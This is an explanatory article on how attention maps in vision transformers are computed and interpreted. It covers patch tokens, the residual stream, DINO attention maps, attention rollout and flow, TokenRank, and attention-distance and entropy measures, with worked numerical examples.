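# Interpreting attention and cross-patch interactions in vision transformers

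## Where do image patches interact in a vision transformer?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes all the vectors together through a stack of identically built layers. It outputs either a label for the image or a set of vectors that other programs can use. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Three years later, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible, treating the patches of an image like the words of a sentence.

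When vision transformers were introduced, most image recognition used convolutional networks, where each layer combines only neighbouring positions, so distant parts of an image interact only after several layers. In a vision transformer, any patch can affect any other from the first layer on, through an operation called attention, which assigns each pair of patches a number between 0 and 1. These numbers can be laid over the image as a map. Whether the map shows what the model used, as it appears to, depends on what the numbers weight and on what else the model does to the patch vectors.

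### From pixels to tokens

ViT-B/16, for example, is the "Base" model, the smallest of the three standard sizes in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' paper, and uses patches 16 pixels wide. Its usual input is a 224 × 224 colour image, which is divided into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 non-overlapping patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers in total. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector called a token, which also has length 768, the width the model keeps throughout.

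The model adds a 197th token, the class token, to the 196 patch tokens. It has no patch of its own and starts out the same for every image. After the last layer, a small classifier uses this token's vector to compute a score for each class. The class token is a convention from text models and is optional. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues dropped it and averaged the patch tokens instead, accuracy was at first very poor. They traced the gap to the learning rate (the step size of training), and with a suitable one the two designs did about equally well. The choice matters more for interpretation, because a class token gives researchers one obvious place to look. Some later models add a few more tokens without a patch, known as registers, because certain background patches receive an unusually large share of attention.

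The layers of a vision transformer don't depend on where a patch sits in the grid, so the model first adds a learned position vector to each token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested how much this helps by fitting a linear classifier to the model's output vectors, using five labelled images per class. Accuracy was 61.4% without position vectors and 64.2% with them. Encoding rows and columns separately did no better, at 64.0%. Removing position information lowers accuracy by only about three points, so a good deal of the information the model uses on this test comes from the content of the patches.

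### Inside one layer

ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, and each has an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-step network. If z stands for all the token vectors that enter a layer, the layer computes

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

and hands z″ to the next layer. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector on its own.

The attention part consists of 12 attention heads that run in parallel. In each head, three learned linear maps turn the vector of token i into a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i), all of length 64. The names suggest a search through a database, and the analogy does no harm as long as one remembers that all three are just projections of the same vector. The head then compares the query of token i with the key of every token j:

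s(i,j) = q(i) · k(j) / √64

A softmax turns the scores in each row into positive weights that sum to 1:

A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i,m))

The head's result for token i is a weighted average of all the value vectors, r(i) = Σⱼ A(i,j) v(j), where the attention weight A(i,j) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j.

For example, suppose there are three tokens and the dot products of one query with their keys are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the result is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33).

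Without the division by 8, the first token would take 99.97% of the weight. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product over 64 of them has variance 64. Vaswani and colleagues scaled the scores because they suspected that scores of that size push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

Some properties of A(i,j) follow directly from the formula and affect how to interpret attention maps. The weights in a row sum to 1, so if the third score rises, the first two weights fall even though those tokens haven't changed. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A high weight may therefore reflect a strong match or only the best of several weak ones. The matrix need not be symmetric, because A(i,j) pairs the query of i with the key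 of j, while A(j,i) pairs the query of j with the key of i. The weight also does not reflect the size of the value vector it multiplies. If the third value vector in the example were (10, 10), that token would add 0.9 to each coordinate despite its weight of 0.09, more than the first token adds to either.

The model joins the 12 results of length 64 into a vector of length 768, multiplies it by another learned matrix and adds the product to the token. The MLP then expands each token's vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the vector back to 768. It processes each token separately, using the same weights. The published dimensions imply that about two thirds of the model's 86 million parameters are in the MLPs.

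Patches exchange information only in the attention step. The initial linear map, the normalisation and the MLPs each work on one token at a time. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) used this fact to control the exchange during training by limiting the outputs of the attention heads and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Some models also combine patches by averaging their tokens at the end, but only after each patch's vector has reached its final form.

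### The residual stream

Each part of a layer adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector is a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. The paper also shows that the usual way of writing attention, in which the heads' results are concatenated and multiplied by one big matrix, is equivalent to computing each head's output separately and summing them. The final vector of any token in ViT-B/16 is therefore a sum of 157 terms: its initial embedding, the outputs of 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and the outputs of 12 MLPs. Only the head outputs can bring in information directly from other tokens.

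Elhage and colleagues worked this out for small language models from which they had removed the MLPs, and they set layer normalisation aside. Murphy applies the same framing to vision transformers. The additive structure carries over, but in a full model the MLPs and normalisation make each term depend nonlinearly on the earlier ones, so the 157 terms are easier to list than to interpret. Vision transformers are simpler in one respect, because every token attends to all 197 tokens, whereas in those language models a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

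According to the same analysis, the attention weights in a head determine which tokens information comes from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information moves. An attention matrix alone therefore shows which tokens information moves between, but not what that information is.

Because of the running total, a token also stops describing only its own patch almost immediately. Suppose the token for a dog's ear attends strongly to the eye token in layer 3, and the collar token attends strongly to the ear token in layer 7. The collar token then contains some information about the eye, even if it never attended noticeably to the eye token. Likewise, a bright spot over the ear in a layer-7 attention map marks a vector at the ear's position that contains information from all over the image.

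### What training adds

The architecture fixes where patches can exchange information, and training settles what they exchange. Most of the research concerns four kinds of training.

Supervised models learn from labeled images, usually the 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes that make up ImageNet. The standard measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model gives the correct class the highest score. An accuracy figure for ViT-B/16 is hard to interpret without knowing how the model was trained. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' ViT-B/16 reached 77.9% when trained on ImageNet alone and 84.0% when first trained on a larger set of 14 million images, in both cases with a final round of training on 384-pixel images. *Visualizing and Understanding Patch Interactions in Vision Transformer* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2022) starts from a baseline of 81.2% for the same design with the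 larger set, at 224 pixels.

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained DINO models without labels. They fed different crops of an image to two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher, and trained the student's class token output to match the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student must learn to match the teacher's output for most of the image after seeing only a small part of it.

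To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They trained an image network and a text network together. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the vectors of an image and its own text and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The model classifies a new image by comparing its vector with the vectors of the class names.

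The fourth kind is the masked autoencoder (MAE). In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid about 75% of the patches at random and trained the model to reconstruct the missing pixels. The main network processes only the visible patches (49 if the image has 196), and a lightweight second network reconstructs the rest.

The accuracies these groups report cannot be used to rank the methods, because Caron and colleagues' 78.2% is for a linear classifier on frozen ViT-B/16 features, while He and colleagues' 87.8% is for the much larger ViT-Huge. The more important result for the study of attention is that Caron and colleagues found the outlines of objects in the last-layer attention of their models, which were trained without labels. They reported that this information does not emerge as clearly in supervised models. Findings about attention in one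 kind of model may therefore not hold in another with the same architecture.

### How much attention one image produces

With 197 tokens, each head computes a 197 by 197 matrix of 38,809 attention weights. If a head spread its attention evenly, each weight would be about 0.005. ViT-B/16 has 144 heads, so it computes about 5.6 million weights for a single image. With patches of 8 pixels, the token count rises to 785 and the number of weights to almost 89 million.

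No one can inspect 5.6 million attention weights one by one, so every attention picture of a model with a normal patch grid is a summary. Someone has chosen a layer, a head or an average over heads, and a row, and a different choice from the same run of the same model can give a different picture. In *ViT-Explainer*, Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) shrank the image to a grid of 3 by 3 patches so that students could inspect every weight in a matrix. With the class token, this gives matrices of 10 by 10. The resulting model sometimes confuses dog breeds, and they warn that its attention may differ in kind from that of a model with a normal grid.

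Not all attention weights affect the prediction. In a model that classifies from the class token, only that token's row matters in the last layer, because the classifier does not use that layer's patch outputs. Changing the other 196 rows in each of the last layer's 12 heads, about 460,000 weights or 8% of the total, would not affect the class scores. Patch-to-patch attention in the last layer may still be informative about the model's internal vectors, but it cannot explain the label.

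### Three things called interaction

Researchers use "patch interactions" to mean at least three different quantities, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from switching between them.

One meaning of "interaction" is the attention weight A(i,j). Ma and colleagues use the word this way. They analyse the weight matrices and leave out the patches' vectors because, they argue, the exchange of information among patches depends mainly on the weights. They describe the output for a patch as a convex combination of all the patches' vectors, meaning an average with positive weights that sum to 1. Strictly, this is true of the value vectors inside one head, before the output matrix is applied and the result is added to the residual stream, which already holds everything from earlier layers.

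Patch similarity, the cosine or dot product between two patches' vectors, is different from attention. An attention score is also a dot product, but the head first applies a different learned map to each vector. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, and a head uses the vector itself as the query and swaps its coordinates to make the key. Two patches with the vector (1, 0) have a similarity of 1 but an attention score of 0, while a patch with (1, 0) and one with (0, 1) have a similarity of 0 and a score of 1. Real heads learn their own maps, so the relation between similarity and attention has to be measured for each head.

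The last kind of interaction is the joint effect of two patches on the output. Two patches interact in this sense if removing both changes a class score by more or less than the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. This can happen with hardly any attention between the two patches, because the class token can gather information from each and the nonlinear MLP that follows can respond to the combination. Attention matrices don't contain this quantity, and a researcher has to run the model again on altered inputs to measure it.

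## How are attention maps drawn?

An attention map starts as one row of one head's attention matrix, A. If patch i covers a dog's ear, row i of A shows how much that patch attends to each token. The entry for the class token is set aside, and the other 196 fill the image's 14 × 14 grid. Each square is coloured by its value, and the grid is laid over the photograph. ViT-B/16 has 144 heads with 197 rows each, so a single image yields 28,368 such maps.

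### Rows and columns

For a classifier, researchers usually draw the class token's row of the attention matrix, because the model computes its class scores from that token. For attention between patches, no row is an equally obvious choice. In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) found no agreed way to draw it. Some researchers draw the row of the patch at the centre of the image, some add up the columns, and some reduce the matrix to its principal components, the few patterns that account for most of its variation.

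Row i holds the attention that token i gives, and column j the attention that token j receives. Take a head with only two tokens and the matrix

A₁ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.2, 0.8]]

where each inner bracket is a row. Token 1 gives 0.6 of its attention to itself and 0.4 to token 2. It receives 0.6 from itself and 0.2 from token 2, a total of 0.8, while token 2 receives 1.2. Every row sums to 1, so the column totals average 1 in a matrix of any size, and a patch with a total of 5 gets five times an even share. Drawing these totals gives one map for the whole head without any choice of a starting patch, though in some models a few background patches dominate it.

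The class token doesn't correspond to any part of the image, so the map omits its column of the attention matrix. If the class token puts 0.9 of its attention on itself, the 196 patches share the remaining 0.1, but the map doesn't show this.

### Choices that change the picture

*Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022), a tutorial for the neural network library Keras, includes working code for drawing attention maps. The code takes the class token's row from each of the 12 heads in the last layer of a ViT-B/16, enlarges each 14 × 14 grid to 224 × 224 pixels, colours it from black to yellow and lays it over the photo at 60% opacity. Most of these steps affect what a viewer concludes.

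The colour scale is probably the most misleading part. The code lets the plotting library set the colour range separately for each head. A head whose weights run from 0.004 to 0.006, which is nearly uniform, therefore gets the same bright yellow as a head that puts 0.3 on one patch. A shared scale would fix this, but it would make some maps nearly black.

Enlarging the grid turns 196 numbers into 50,176 pixels. The enlarged map still shows where attention falls only to within a patch 16 pixels wide, even though its smoothness makes attention appear to follow the edge of an object. A finer map needs more patches. Caron and colleagues used 480-pixel images and a model with 8-pixel patches, which gives a 60 × 60 grid.

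Averaging the heads hides patterns that appear in only a few of them. If one head puts 0.30 of its attention on a patch and the other 11 put 0.005 each, the average is 0.03. Drawing the heads separately avoids this problem, but it gives the viewer 12 maps to look at, and researchers may be tempted to publish only the best one.

Gosthipaty and Paul chose a DINO model for their heatmaps because it produces better ones. That is reasonable in a tutorial, but it means the attention maps people see most often come from models whose attention looks good when plotted.

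### The DINO maps

DINO also made these pictures popular. Caron and colleagues drew the class token's row for each head in the last layer of ViT-S/8, a smaller model with 8-pixel patches and six heads per layer, and gave each head its own colour. Different heads attended to different objects or parts of objects, including some half-hidden bushes and a small flag. Maps drawn from the rows of chosen patches also separated one object from another.

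They then turned each map into a mask by keeping the patches that together hold 60% of the attention, and compared the mask with the true object outlines in PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of annotated photographs. The score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the area the mask and object share divided by the total area they cover together, given here as a percentage.

| Source of the mask | 16-pixel patches | 8-pixel patches |
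|---|---|---|
| DINO model | 45.9 | 44.7 |
| Supervised model | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| Random baseline | 22.0 | 21.8 |

The gap between DINO and the supervised models is large, and the supervised models barely beat the random baseline. The absolute values need more careful interpretation because Caron and colleagues used each model's best head, which can't be identified without knowing where the object is. They also point out that the maps are smooth and were not optimised as masks.

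The supervised ViT-S in the same paper classifies ImageNet images with 79.8% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for a linear classifier on the DINO model's features. So a model can label images at least as well even when its last-layer attention maps outline objects much less clearly.

DINO is not the only model whose attention maps outline objects. *Teaching Matters* (2022) applied the same 60% rule at every layer, using object outlines from another dataset, PartImageNet. Maps from MAE, BEiT (which also learns by filling in masked patches) and MoCo (which learns by matching views of an image) overlapped the objects about as well as DINO's. Late-layer maps from supervised and CLIP models were much worse, but their early and middle layers came closer to the other models. The usual practice of drawing the last layer therefore favors some models over others. Averaging the patch tokens' rows worked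 about as well as using the class token's row, which weakens the idea that the class token attends to the object better than patch tokens do.

Later segmentation methods build on these maps. The survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes the basic method, which averages the dot products of the class token's query with the patches' keys over the heads of the last layer, then applies a threshold. These dot products are the scores before the softmax. Within one head, the softmax doesn't change the ranking of the patches, but averaging over several heads can give a different ranking depending on whether the softmax is applied first.

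### Tools for looking at many maps

A pattern in one map may be an accident of that image. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an interactive tool that shows a head's behaviour on several images in one plot. Each token appears as two points, one for its query and one for its key, and a query should lie close to the keys it matches.

Distance and attention don't automatically agree, so Yeh and colleagues first adjust the vectors in two ways that don't change the attention weights. They shift all the keys of a head by the same vector, which changes every score in a row by the same amount and so doesn't affect the softmax output. They also multiply the queries by a constant and divide the keys by it, which leaves the dot products unchanged. They then reduce the 64-dimensional vectors to two or three dimensions for plotting. On a set of photographs, the average rank correlation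 between distance and dot product was −0.884 for a ViT with 16-pixel patches and −0.873 for one with 32-pixel patches. Nearness in the plot is thus a good but imperfect indicator of attention.

Clicking a point opens the image, with the chosen patch's row of attention weights applied as a transparency mask. The tool can also draw an arrow from each patch to the patch it attends to most, or show all connections with weights above 0.1. Yeh and colleagues tried drawing every weight but dropped the idea because the result was unreadable.

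To look for specialised heads, they fed the 32-pixel model artificial images with gradients of brightness and colour, then browsed the plots of all 144 heads. They found one head that groups grey patches by brightness and another that groups coloured patches by hue. With striped images, they found a third that sorts patches by the frequency and angle of the stripes. A search through that many plots will often turn up what looks like a pattern, and each plot holds only ten images for this model (four for the model with smaller patches). The findings are good hypotheses about single heads, but they need separate tests. As one test, a vision scientist they interviewed suggested giving the model the same striped patch on a zebra and on an umbrella to see whether the attention changes.

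Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed the tool in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* through weekly discussions with five deep-learning researchers. It draws a head's attention matrix both as a grid of coloured cells and as two parallel rows of tokens joined by lines, and the user sets a threshold to hide weaker weights. Pointing at a token shows two masked copies of the input image, one for the token's row in the matrix and one for its column.

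They also tried to list every kind of map a head can produce. They took each head's patch-to-patch weights on 1,000 ImageNet images, half from the classes the model predicts best and half from those it predicts worst, and kept only the strongest 1%. They then used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and restore it, to reduce each matrix to a short code, and grouped the heads by these codes. They counted 13 patterns, all built from diagonal lines, horizontal lines, vertical lines and blocks. A diagonal means every patch attends to itself or to a patch at a fixed offset. A vertical line means many patches attend to the same one. The diagonal and horizontal patterns occur mostly in early layers and hardly depend on the image, while the vertical and block patterns occur mostly in later layers and depend on it.

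Li and colleagues switched off each head in turn for one photo of a macaw and measured how far the probability of "macaw" fell. Of the three heads that mattered most, only one gives a map that looks like an explanation. In that head, which is in the last layer, the class token's row highlights four groups of patches that cover the blue wings, the kind of picture that ends up in papers. The other two heads are in the first layer. One makes every patch attend to itself, so each of its maps shows a single bright square. The other mattered because of the class token's attention to itself, which cannot appear on the photo.

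ViT-Explainer, by Hernandez and colleagues, is a tool for students. Users can point at any patch in a 3 × 3 grid to see that patch's attention row as an overlay, and they can switch between heads and layers. The tool also applies the model's final classifier to the class token after every layer, so users can watch the class scores settle. Six computer science students from one university, five of whom already knew something about transformers, spent about 20 minutes on a guided tour and then explored images of their own. They gave the tool an average of 90.4 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, with all six scores above 85. Five said it helped them understand attention between patches. The main complaint was that they couldn't tell what was clickable.

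The study reports no comparison group and no test of what the students had learned, so it is evidence that the tool is pleasant to use but little evidence that it teaches. The sample of six is also too small to rule out much. If only 61% of such students liked the tool, everyone in a random group of six would like it about one time in twenty. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small and too uniform to generalise from, especially to beginners.

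### Attention rollout

Each of the maps above covers a single layer, and the tokens of a late layer no longer represent their own patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, found this problem in language models. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. It was right 96% of the time, but in the examples they plotted, its attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. To address this problem, they introduced attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input.

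Rollout begins by averaging the heads of each layer into a single matrix, W. The next step accounts for the residual stream. If V stands for the token vectors and attention adds W V to them, the new vectors are

V + W V = (W + I) V

where I is the identity matrix, in which each token has a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on all others. The rows of W + I sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them:

Â = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

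Finally, they multiply the matrices of all layers, with the last layer on the left, to account for every path information can take. For example, information from the eye patch can reach the ear token in layer 2 through any token in layer 1. Each path's weight is the product of the weights of its two steps, and the matrix product's entry for this pair of tokens is the sum of these path weights.

With the matrix A₁ from above as layer 1 and A₂ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.9, 0.1]] as layer 2, the mixed matrices are

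Â₁ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.1, 0.9]]

Â₂ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.45, 0.55]]

The entry for token 1's share in itself is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625, and the whole product is

Â₂ Â₁ = [[0.625, 0.375], [0.415, 0.585]]

In layer 2, token 2 gives 0.9 of its attention to token 1, so a map of that layer would highlight almost only token 1. But rollout assigns the larger share, 0.585, to token 2 itself.

This result depends on the half-and-half mixture of identity and attention. Without the identity, token 2's row would be (0.56, 0.44), and token 1 would have the larger share. With nine parts identity to one part attention, the row would be about (0.10, 0.90). The factor of one half assumes that attention adds as much to a token as the token already carries, and the weights alone don't show whether that is true. Gosthipaty and Paul quote a shorter description of rollout from Dosovitskiy and colleagues,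 who used it to make pictures for the larger ViT-L/16. That description leaves out the identity, although Gosthipaty and Paul's code includes it.

Rollout also makes the maps of different tokens more alike with each layer, because each new layer replaces the rows of the product with weighted averages of the rows below. In Â₁ the two tokens differ by 0.7 in the share they assign to token 1, in Â₂ by 0.3, and in the product by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. After 12 layers like Â₁ the difference would be 0.014, and both tokens would have practically the same map. Real models have more tokens and a different matrix in each layer, but their rows also become more alike. Rollout is therefore better for mapping the class token than for comparing patches.

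To study a single head in a late layer, Abnar and Zuidema multiply that head's attention matrix by the rollout of all the layers below it, because the heads in those layers have already mixed their information. On their verb model, rollout from the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention weights. On another language model, they compared both with gradients instead, and neither agreed much.

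### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method that starts from the same mixed matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. The attention from a late token to an input token is then the maximum flow, which is the most that could pass between them through the whole network without exceeding any pipe's capacity. The smallest weight along a path limits how much that path can carry, whereas rollout multiplies the weights.

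In the two-layer example, the flow from token 1 to input 1 is min(0.75, 0.8) = 0.75 through token 1 itself plus min(0.25, 0.1) = 0.1 through token 2, for a total of 0.85. The flow to input 2 is min(0.75, 0.2) + min(0.25, 0.9) = 0.45. The two flows add up to 1.3 because the method computes each one separately, with the full capacity of every connection available. They can be used to rank the inputs, but not as shares of a total.

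With more layers, paths overlap, and computing flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm to allocate the capacity they share. Abnar and Zuidema give a running time that grows as d × n² for rollout and d² × n⁴ for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. For ViT-B/16, these come to about 466,000 and 217 billion. They are growth rates, not operation counts, but they make flow hard to justify for images.

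In the language examples in "Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers", attention flow spread its weight over a set of important words, while attention rollout concentrated on fewer. The paper argues that flow is more reliable, because rollout's stricter calculation rests on too many simplifications to make it more accurate.

### Attention as a Markov chain

The entries in each row of an attention matrix are positive and sum to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The matrix then describes a Markov chain, in which a walker on token i steps to token j with probability A(i,j). Drawing a row shows where the walker is likely to land after one step from a chosen token, and summing each column shows the same for a random starting token. Rollout is a walk from the last layer down to the input, in which the walker has a 50% chance of staying put at each layer.

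Erel and colleagues worked out these correspondences and then let the walker take more than one step in the same matrix. If the walker starts from token 1 in A₁, its probabilities of being on each token after one step are (0.6, 0.4), which is token 1's ordinary attention row. After two steps they are (0.44, 0.56), after three (0.376, 0.624), and they converge to (1/3, 2/3) whether the walker starts from token 1 or token 2. This is the stationary vector of the matrix, since one more step leaves it unchanged. The probability for token 1 is 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 1/3, which leaves 2/3 for token 2.

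Erel and colleagues call the stationary vector TokenRank, after PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links that lead to them. Column totals would give the two tokens 0.4 and 0.6 of the attention. TokenRank gives token 2 more than 0.6, because attention from a token that receives a lot of attention counts for more. To ensure that there is exactly one stationary vector, they let the walker occasionally jump to a random token, as PageRank does with web pages. Mixing in the identity, which altered rollout so much, doesn't change TokenRank, though the walk takes longer to converge.

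How much longer depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix. For A₁ it is 0.4, so each step shrinks the distance to the stationary vector to 0.4 of what it was. A high value indicates that the walker lingers within groups of tokens, which in images tend to be patches of similar regions. Matrices with random entries have very low values. Erel and colleagues therefore weight each head by this eigenvalue when averaging, so that heads without structure count for less.

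TokenRank's gains are mostly small. In one test, the highest-ranked tokens were erased step by step from the attention matrices of several classifiers, and the area under the accuracy curve was measured on 5,000 ImageNet images. A lower area means that the ranking found tokens the model needed. For supervised ViTs, TokenRank scored 0.26, column totals 0.27 and a random order 0.79, so nearly all of the improvement over chance comes from using attention at all. TokenRank was clearly better only for DINOv2, the successor to DINO, where it scored 0.64 against 0.70 for the next best ranking. In another test, a linear classifier was trained on the maps alone to tell apart the ten classes of a small image set. With maps from DINO, its accuracy was 77.5% using TokenRank, 75.5% using column totals and 79.9% using the class token's row.

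Two steps of the walk, using the weighted heads of an image-generating model called FLUX, also produced good object masks, beating the previous best method on two of three measures. That is enough to justify the second step for making masks. It is harder to justify as a description of the model, which uses each attention matrix once and then moves on to a layer with a different one. Erel and colleagues accept that attention acts only directly and defend the extra steps as useful.

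### What the weights leave out

Every map in this section uses only the model's attention weights. Rollout ignores each head's value and output matrices and assumes that a token passes itself on in proportion to its attention weight. A patch with a small weight and a long value vector therefore ranks too low. TokenRank and attention flow have the same problem.

Rollout also leaves out the MLPs, which can amplify or erase the information attention has just brought into a patch. The usual justification is that MLPs move nothing between patches, but rollout still carries that information to the next layer as if the MLP had not changed it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a study of transformers that predict a single number, acknowledges this limit by defining terms such as "influence" and "information flow" as what the rollout matrix encodes, not how the hidden vectors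 actually evolve.

Rollout doesn't work directly on some architectures. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it for a standard ViT but not for Swin-Tiny, which computes attention inside small windows and merges patches between stages, so its attention matrices don't line up for multiplication.

Attention weights are also never negative, so a map of them can't show whether a patch raises or lowers a class score. Suppose the class token gives 0.4 of its attention to a collar and 0.4 to a food bowl. If the information from the collar raises the "dog" score by 0.8 and the information from the bowl lowers it by 0.8, the effects cancel, but the two patches are equally bright on the map.

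*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* describes rollout as closer to the model's own routing of information than gradient-based maps, but not specific to any class. Rollout's calculation does not involve the class, so for a photo of a dog beside a cat, it gives the same map whether the question is why the model scored "dog" so high or why it scored "cat" at all. Methods that use the gradient of a class score are meant to distinguish the two classes.

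## How far and how widely do patches attend?

An attention map shows where one patch attends in one image. To compare whole models, researchers reduce each attention matrix to a few numbers and average them over many images. These numbers usually measure how far away the attended patches are, how many patches the attention is spread over, and how much the attention varies between heads or between starting patches.

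### Distance and entropy

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced attention distance as the counterpart of a receptive field, the area of the image that a unit in a convolutional network responds to. For a starting patch i, it is the average distance to all patches, weighted by attention:

D(i) = Σⱼ A(i,j) d(i,j)

Here d(i,j) is the distance in pixels between patches i and j. A head's mean attention distance is the average of D(i) over all starting patches and images.

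In a row of four 16-pixel patches, the patches lie 0, 16, 32 and 48 pixels from the first. If the first patch attends to them with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its attention-weighted mean distance is 1.6 + 3.2 + 4.8 = 9.6 pixels. With uniform weights of 0.25, it is 24 pixels.

Entropy measures how widely the attention spreads, wherever it goes:

H(i) = −Σⱼ A(i,j) ln A(i,j)

The uneven weights above have an entropy of 0.94 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The uniform weights have ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four patches. Raising e to the entropy gives a number that is easier to interpret. By this measure, the uneven weights are as spread out as uniform attention over about 2.6 patches.

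Entropy and attention distance can't substitute for each other. Moving the weight of 0.7 to the far end of the row leaves the entropy at 0.94 nats but raises the distance from 9.6 to 38.4 pixels.

### Do heads, or patches, attend alike?

Two heads can have the same entropy and still attend to different patches. Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, compared the heads of a layer using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two heads have attention rows P and Q for the same starting patch, the divergence is Σⱼ P(j) ln(P(j)/Q(j)), which is 0 if the rows are identical. The rows (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) have the same entropy, but their KL divergence is 1.17 nats.

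Whether different starting patches attend alike within one head is a separate matter. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, measured it with normalised mutual information (NMI), which captures how much the starting patch determines where the attention goes. If N is the number of patches and H(k) the entropy of the average row,

NMI = (H(k) − average of H(i)) / √(ln N × H(k))

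If every patch has the same attention row, the average row equals that row, so the numerator and the NMI are both 0. Park and colleagues call this attention collapse. The table gives all three measures for some invented heads on the row of four patches, averaged over the four starting patches.

| What each patch attends to | Distance (pixels) | Entropy (nats) | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to itself, 0.1 to each other patch | 8.0 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
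| 0.7 to the leftmost patch, 0.1 to each other patch | 22.4 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.25 to every patch | 20.0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Everything to the patch two places away | 32.0 | 0 | 1 |

A high NMI therefore doesn't mean that attention is local, although the two often occur together in real models. *Hybrid Distillation* (2023) uses distance and NMI together as a measure of "diversity", which is convenient but hides the difference between them.

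### From local to global, with exceptions

The best-known finding about attention distance comes from *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021), which averaged the distance over 5,000 images for several models trained on JFT-300M, a set of about 300 million images. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others across the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads attended globally. The early layers of a convolutional network are local by design, whereas these models learned local attention in some of their early heads.

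Raghu and colleagues also compared the first layer's heads with the early layers of a convolutional network. They grouped the heads from most local to most global and scored how similar each group's output was to the convolutional features. The similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew, so heads that attend over different distances also tend to compute different things, at least in the first layer.

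When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the large ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 did not develop local heads in their early layers, and they classified much worse. Raghu and colleagues suggest that early local processing is important for strong performance. Consistent with this, the smaller ViT-B/32 did develop local heads on ImageNet alone, and it performed about as well as when it had trained on the larger set first. But ViT-B/32 also has larger patches, so the comparison doesn't show whether model size or patch size made the difference.

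A small controlled experiment separates locality from accuracy. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained an eight-layer model with 2.4 million parameters on CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32-pixel images in 100 classes. They tried all eight combinations of three common training techniques. One, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the labels accordingly. Another, AutoAugment, alters the images' colours and geometry.

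| Training | Test accuracy | Distance of the most local head |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three techniques | 48.5% | 0.316 |
| CutMix only | 55.1% | 0.021 |
| AutoAugment only | 55.2% | 0.254 |
| All three | 63.4% | 0.008 |

Attention distance here is a fraction of the diagonal of the 8 × 8 patch grid, on which uniform attention would score about 0.42. CutMix and AutoAugment raised accuracy equally, but only CutMix produced very local heads, plausibly because it makes the model recognise objects from parts of an image.

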